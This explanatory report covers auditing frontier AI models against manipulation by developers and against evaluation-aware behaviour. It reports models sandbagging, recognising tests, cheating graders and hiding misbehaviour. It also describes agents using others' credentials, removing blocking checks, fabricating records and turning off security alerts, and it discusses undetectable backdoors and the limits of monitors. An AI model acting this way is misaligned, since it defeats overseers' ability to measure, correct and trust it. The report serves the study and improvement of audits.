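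Other changes can also go undetected. Zhang and colleagues deliberately ignore changes in reasoning effort because these don't let a reseller overcharge, but a model that reasons less may solve far fewer cyber exercises. They also cite GhostPrint, a study in which a weaker model learned to imitate another model's signature. Training a model to fail only cyber tasks might barely change the pattern of random digits it produces. A developer that knows the test can also keep its changes small enough to delay detection, as Harris and colleagues showed.

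A mismatch doesn't prove deception either. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers that claimed to serve the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of real differences in numerical precision and low-level software. An auditor who finds a mismatch should first ask the developer about these differences, then repeat some of the safety tests on the public version to see whether the results change.

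### Committing to the weights

A cryptographic commitment can catch differences that are too small for a statistical test to detect. Before testing starts, the developer gives the auditor a hash of the file containing the model's weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so if the auditor can check the file, the developer cannot later pass off the previous release as the audited model.

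Proving which file is running is difficult. A developer could keep the approved file on a disk and serve customers a different model. Hardware attestation could expose this, unless the developer tampers with the machines. A mathematical proof that the committed weights produced a given answer could also expose it, but Godinot and colleagues note that such proofs need the provider's cooperation and can take a lot of computing power.

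A commitment to the weights also can't detect configuration drift, in which the product's settings change but the weights don't. The auditor can ask for a commitment to the settings as well, but then every routine update causes a mismatch that someone has to review. If the developer tuned the model to the test before committing to the weights, the hash only confirms that the tuned weights haven't changed.

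### What deeper access reveals

The case for giving auditors more than black-box access rests partly on the theorem about flexible models. If no choice of queries beats random sampling, the auditor needs other kinds of evidence. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list tests that deeper access makes possible. An auditor can use gradients to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. It can examine activations to learn how the model represents a request, and alter them to see what changes. It can also compare a model's safety before and after further training.

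Further training is particularly useful against tuning to the test. If a small amount of training on unrelated hacking tasks raises the cyber score from 6 to 25, the model probably had the ability already. The auditor should give an older, weaker model the same training as a control, to check that the training didn't teach the skill from scratch.

Access to the software around the model also helps auditors, because a rule that sends their account to another model may be a few readable lines of code. Security researchers later found Volkswagen's test-recognition logic in the engine software. If the developer has trained the model itself to recognize tests, that is much harder to find in the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no practical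 amount of black-box testing will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even full access to the weights does not help auditors find it.

Chou and colleagues set out how much disclosure it takes to catch the two kinds of manipulation they studied:

| What the auditor receives | Edited parameters | Model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Escapes | Escapes |
| Black-box testing as well | Escapes | Escapes |
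| Training data and code as well | Auditor finds it | Escapes |
| A plan for choosing the model, registered in advance, as well | Auditor finds it | Auditor finds it |

Audits that reproduce a model from the developer's training code assume that penalties deter outright lies, so a developer that supplied false code could still hide an edit to the model. Even with honest disclosure, the auditor can reproduce the chosen model exactly without learning about the versions the developer rejected. A frontier developer could register in advance how it will choose between versions, including which safety scores it will consider. This takes little effort, but the auditor would still need complete training records to check that the developer followed the plan.

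### More tests or more informative ones

Running more tests is a poor way to deal with a developer that recognises the auditor's queries. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests, so that 59 tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the developer recognises 90% of the auditor's queries and sends them to a safe model, the auditor gets harmful answers only 0.5% of the time and needs 598 tests for the same chance. If the auditor disguises the queries well enough to halve the recognition rate to 45%, about 108 tests are enough.

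The problem is worse if the developer recognises the auditor's account, because every result from that account is then wrong. If the chance of recognition is 90%, detection power cannot exceed 10%, even with a million queries. Using several unconnected accounts would help far more than sending more queries.

| Defence | Extra work | What the auditor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Private tests | New questions for each audit | Scores that say more about ability outside the test |
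| Disguised or hidden queries | Separate accounts, or a larger set for the developer to answer | Answers that the developer cannot easily tailor |
| Identity tests | Often a few hundred short requests | Evidence that results apply to the public product |
| Commitment to weights | A hash for each version and a check of running machines | The same, including for very small changes |
| White-box access | Specialist time and security arrangements | Evidence that doesn't rely on the model's answers alone |

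Identity tests are the only defence that mainly adds to the number of queries, and on their own they don't show how dangerous a model is. They are still good value, because a few hundred short requests cost much less than repeating long cyber exercises on the public product. The other defences mostly make each test more informative, although private tests also require a steady supply of new questions.

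In an ordinary audit, the auditor can reasonably get a commitment before testing, then use private exercises, and then compare the tested model with the public one through ordinary accounts. If the score is close to a danger threshold, or the developer has a strong reason to understate the model's abilities, the auditor should put further effort into training the model and inspecting the serving code before running more of the same exercises.

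## When the model behaves differently under test

Even if an honest developer supplies the released model and complete records, an audit can still mislead, because the model itself may respond to the test. It can distort the results in several ways:

- It sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities, so the auditor underestimates what it can do.
- It behaves better in the test than in ordinary use, so the auditor underestimates how often it causes harm.
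- It behaves worse in the test than in use, for example because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. The auditor then overestimates the harm.
- It cheats, for example by finding the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Its score then no longer measures the skill in question.

A model can cheat without recognising that it is being tested, but the other distortions usually depend on evaluation awareness. Awareness does not distort the results if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises the test.

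*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) reproduces an early example from Claude 3.7. The model had read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment, and it planned to give some wrong answers to stay below the 50% threshold. It then reasoned that the real test might be whether it would cheat, and submitted the correct answers. The evaluator got an accurate score only because the model changed its guess about the purpose of the test.

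### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation served a practical task or measured performance. They scored each model by AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5.

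Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

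Models can recognise tests far more often than they mention them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested six open models on 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Yet in every model, a simple calculation on the activations could distinguish tests from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

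Developers don't have to train for this ability. The developer of the Olmo models publishes versions from each training stage, and Heidari and colleagues found the distinction in versions from before any training on how to answer users. It became clearer after that training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of test runs in which a model reasoned about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, also describes models searching for the scripts that would grade them.

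The trend continued in 2026. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Meta's Muse Spark, which Apollo tested in May, had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed until then. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

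Rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because graders apply different rules. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count both hedged remarks, such as "this might be a test", and comments about being in a simulated environment, while Heidari and colleagues told their grader to choose the lower category when in doubt.

### The argument for expecting strategic behaviour

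Kovařík and colleagues argue from this trend that many tests will stop being informative. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any conclusion based on tests assumes that behaviour in testing is informative about behaviour in use.
2. That assumption can fail if a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, plans well enough to serve them, and can tell tests from use.
3. Early forms of all three already exist, and developers are trying to build much more capable systems.
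4. Auditors should therefore design tests that remain informative even if the model adjusts to them, unless they have strong evidence that it cannot.

A model could behave differently under test without being conscious or having real desires. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to keep digital organisms replicating slowly by checking their replication rate in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all others, although none of them could plan.

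In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it if every answer is secure. Customers then use it 10,000 times. The table shows how the results for a misaligned model, which prefers to write insecure code, depend on what the model can recognise. The last row assumes, for illustration, that 5% of real tasks contain an unmistakable sign of real use.

| What the misaligned model does | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Insecure answers in 10,000 uses, if it passes |
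|---|---|---|
| Fails at a fixed rate of 1% | About 1 in 23,000 | 100 |
| Chooses the best rate for its goals, but can't tell tests from use | 37% | 10 |
| Misbehaves only when certain that the use is real | 100% | 500 |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | Up to 10,000 |

In the second row, the model fails about once in 1,000 answers, because a higher rate would make detection too likely. If the auditor initially thought there was a 50% chance of misalignment, a perfect result lowers that to 27%. With 2,000 tests, the model would halve its failure rate. It would still pass 37% of the time, but would give only about 5 insecure answers in use. More tests therefore reduce the harm here without making detection more likely, but they have no benefit in the last two rows.

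Kovařík and colleagues also point out that tests can reveal only harm that evaluators can recognise. If a flaw looks like an honest mistake, or nobody notices it, a model could produce it in every test and still pass.

Kovařík and colleagues argue that auditors should not wait for more evidence of scheming before redesigning their tests, because scheming might go unnoticed when it first occurs and remedies take time to develop. They consider two other views speculative until someone has developed and tested the methods: that evaluators will always be able to make tests realistic enough, and that tools for reading a model's internals will expose scheming. The results from *EvalDetectBench* suggest that tests are not yet realistic enough.

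Some critics argue that testing will fail for superintelligent systems whatever auditors do, so better tests would create a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues answer that the evidence for this is far from conclusive. They also warn against treating their calculations as predictions.

That warning matters because the calculations assume a model that consistently pursues one goal and picks the best strategy for it. In its four-company review, METR knew of no model that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The case for taking test awareness seriously now rests more on experiments that measured how it changes behaviour.

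### How awareness changes behaviour

In a September 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions such as lying, breaking rules and underperforming on purpose. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the evaluation covered 26 test set-ups. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

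The training also made the models mention tests more often, so the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to see whether these remarks affected behavior. Removing remarks about being tested increased covert actions, and adding them reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, where the models have less reason to suspect a test.

A small experiment from November 2026 found a similar effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was from a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. On a different task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway. The work took a couple of days,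 and peralice calls it very tentative.

This design needs few runs when the effect is large. An auditor who ran the task 34 times with the added line and 34 times without it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 34% to 7%, at the usual 5% significance level. For the same chance of detecting a drop from 57% to 53%, the auditor would need about 2,400 runs with the line and 2,400 without it. The comparison can understate the effect, because a model may suspect a test even without the line.

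OpenAI found the opposite effect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

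The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they mistook the warning for such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

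An auditor can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because even the direction of the error depends on the test. The results may still be useful for ranking models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better scores on this test also tended to do better in real use.

Reports also need to estimate how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, not only how often it recognises one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools for reading its internals linked test awareness to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better or worse in use than in the audit. Other researchers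 have sometimes found that awareness has little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, excluding the attempts with cheating removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

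More runs would not have settled which figure to use. A run in which the model cheats shows that it found a shortcut, but not whether it could have done the task without one. The auditor can find out only by closing the loophole and testing again, and may need a new task if the flaw is part of the design. The cheating rate is also a result, because a model that exploits loopholes in a test may do the same in a customer's system.

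*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws in a task more often when they reasoned for longer. An auditor who lets a model reason for longer to bring out its abilities should therefore also check more of the successful runs for cheating.

Models may also cheat less in visible ways without having better intentions. Apollo Research asked in July 2026 whether models were becoming aligned or only getting better at doing what they believe a grader rewards. It found that the reinforcement learning used for production models increased this reward-seeking.

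### What auditors can do

Auditors have several ways to detect these distortions or reduce them. Each needs different access:

| Method | What the auditor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests | Builds tests from real tasks and checks how easily models recognise them | Real tasks and tools from the developer; black-box access for the check |
| Further training | Trains the model on the task to bring out withheld ability | Grey-box access |
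| Inspection of internal activity | Looks for signs of test awareness in the activations, or suppresses them | White-box access |
| Reading the reasoning | Searches for remarks about tests or plans to underperform | The model's raw written reasoning |
| Comparison with ordinary use | Checks test results against records of similar real tasks | Usage records, which the developer holds |

#### Realistic tests

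The benchmarks that developers use are easy to recognise. Three of the newest models that Li and colleagues tested gave transcripts from a group of these benchmarks an average score above 0.83, where 1 means that every question pointed to a test.

OpenAI makes tests more realistic by replaying real conversations, with users' identities removed, and letting a new model continue them. For programming tasks, a second model imitates the responses of the user's software. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in these imitations can still reveal that the model is being tested, and that scenarios that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI also reported that when it improved a model's results on tests based on past incidents, the model behaved more safely in use.

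Auditors also need to measure realism fairly, by comparing tests with real conversations from the same family of models. Otherwise, they may mistake a difference in style for a difference in realism. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed came from which model wrote the replies. Every model they tested rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like.

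#### Further training

AISI tested this method in an auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify which ones did, using black-box tests, the models' internal activity and further training.

The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Black-box tests failed because a sandbagging model could perform just like a weaker one. Further training worked best at recovering ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

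Further training is therefore better for measuring a model's ability than for judging its honesty. If the score stays below the danger threshold after training, the auditor has stronger evidence for the developer's claim, whether or not the model was holding back. If the score rises above the threshold, the developer should treat the ability as real, because someone else could train the model in the same way.

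The game is limited evidence because people had trained these models to underperform, and a model that began underperforming on its own might respond differently. The auditor also needs a correct demonstration, which may not exist for a task no expert has solved.

#### Inspection of internal activity

The calculations that Heidari and colleagues used to detect test awareness are not yet reliable enough to rule it out in any single test. An AUROC of 0.7 means that a calculation ranks a test and a real conversation in the wrong order about 30% of the time. In some layers of the Olmo models, the calculations did worse than chance, so an auditor has to find a suitable layer using examples already known to be tests or real conversations.

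Auditors can also change the model's activations, which is called steering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Steering then made it behave during a test as it did with real users. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to take misaligned actions, which shows that the unsteered results were too favourable.

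Strong steering can also damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some settings. Before attributing a change in behaviour to awareness, an auditor should therefore check that the steered model still performs well on ordinary tasks.

#### Reading the reasoning

Searching for remarks about tests takes the least effort of these methods, and it can show what the model thought the test was about, as in OpenAI's study of warnings. But it gives only a lower limit on awareness. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relationship between the internal signs of awareness on a question and whether the model mentioned a test in its answer.

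A clear remark is therefore good evidence that the model recognised the test, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it did not. The method also depends on developers keeping the model's reasoning readable. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers protect both readable reasoning and meaningful access for outside evaluators.

#### Comparison with ordinary use

Records of real use give the most direct evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. They have revealed problems that OpenAI did not anticipate, such as an agent that turned off security alerts because a user had asked it not to send Slack messages.

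The main difficulty is that serious failures are rare. In replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5.6 Sol took an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 cases. An auditor would have to examine about 1,200 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such action, and more if the monitoring software missed some. OpenAI warns that its staff's work may not resemble other uses, and that safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next.

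Usage records also can't replace tests of dangerous abilities, because few users ask for help with a serious attack and filters should stop those who do. Outside evaluators rarely see these records unless they work inside the company. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI needs these records to support its claim about subversion during internal use.

### Different evidence instead of more runs

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If it is, there is a 50% chance that it recognises the test and always behaves well in it, and a 50% chance that it doesn't recognise the test and fails 5% of runs. The auditor can also use a second method, such as inspecting the model's internal activity, which flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. These figures are illustrative.

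| Evidence, all of it favourable | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 59 clean runs | 11.6% |
| 1,000 clean runs | 11.1% |
| 59 clean runs and a clean result from the second method | 4.2% |

The first 59 runs are worthwhile because they nearly rule out a dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test. The next 941 runs lower the risk by only half a percentage point. The second method lowers it by more than 7 points, even though it misses 30% of dangerous models.

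The gain depends on the second method working when the model recognises the test. If that method exposed only 20% of dangerous models, the risk would still be about 10%. Two methods that analyse the same test runs may also fail together, so checking usage or training records can add more than analysing those runs in another way.

Varied runs are more useful than repeated ones. OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour by changing the task after each response. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up replacement records without telling the user. A model might still recognise these searches as tests, and because the agents look for the worst cases, the results don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

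An auditor can therefore start with a modest number of runs and a small comparison to check whether awareness changes the results. If it doesn't, further runs reduce sampling error. If it does, the remaining time is better spent on the other methods, as far as the developer allows.

Anthropic takes a similar approach to its own models. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company is making its tests more realistic but also intends to keep parallel lines of argument, because its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

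An outside auditor without that access may have to withhold a conclusion. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator refused to assess a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.
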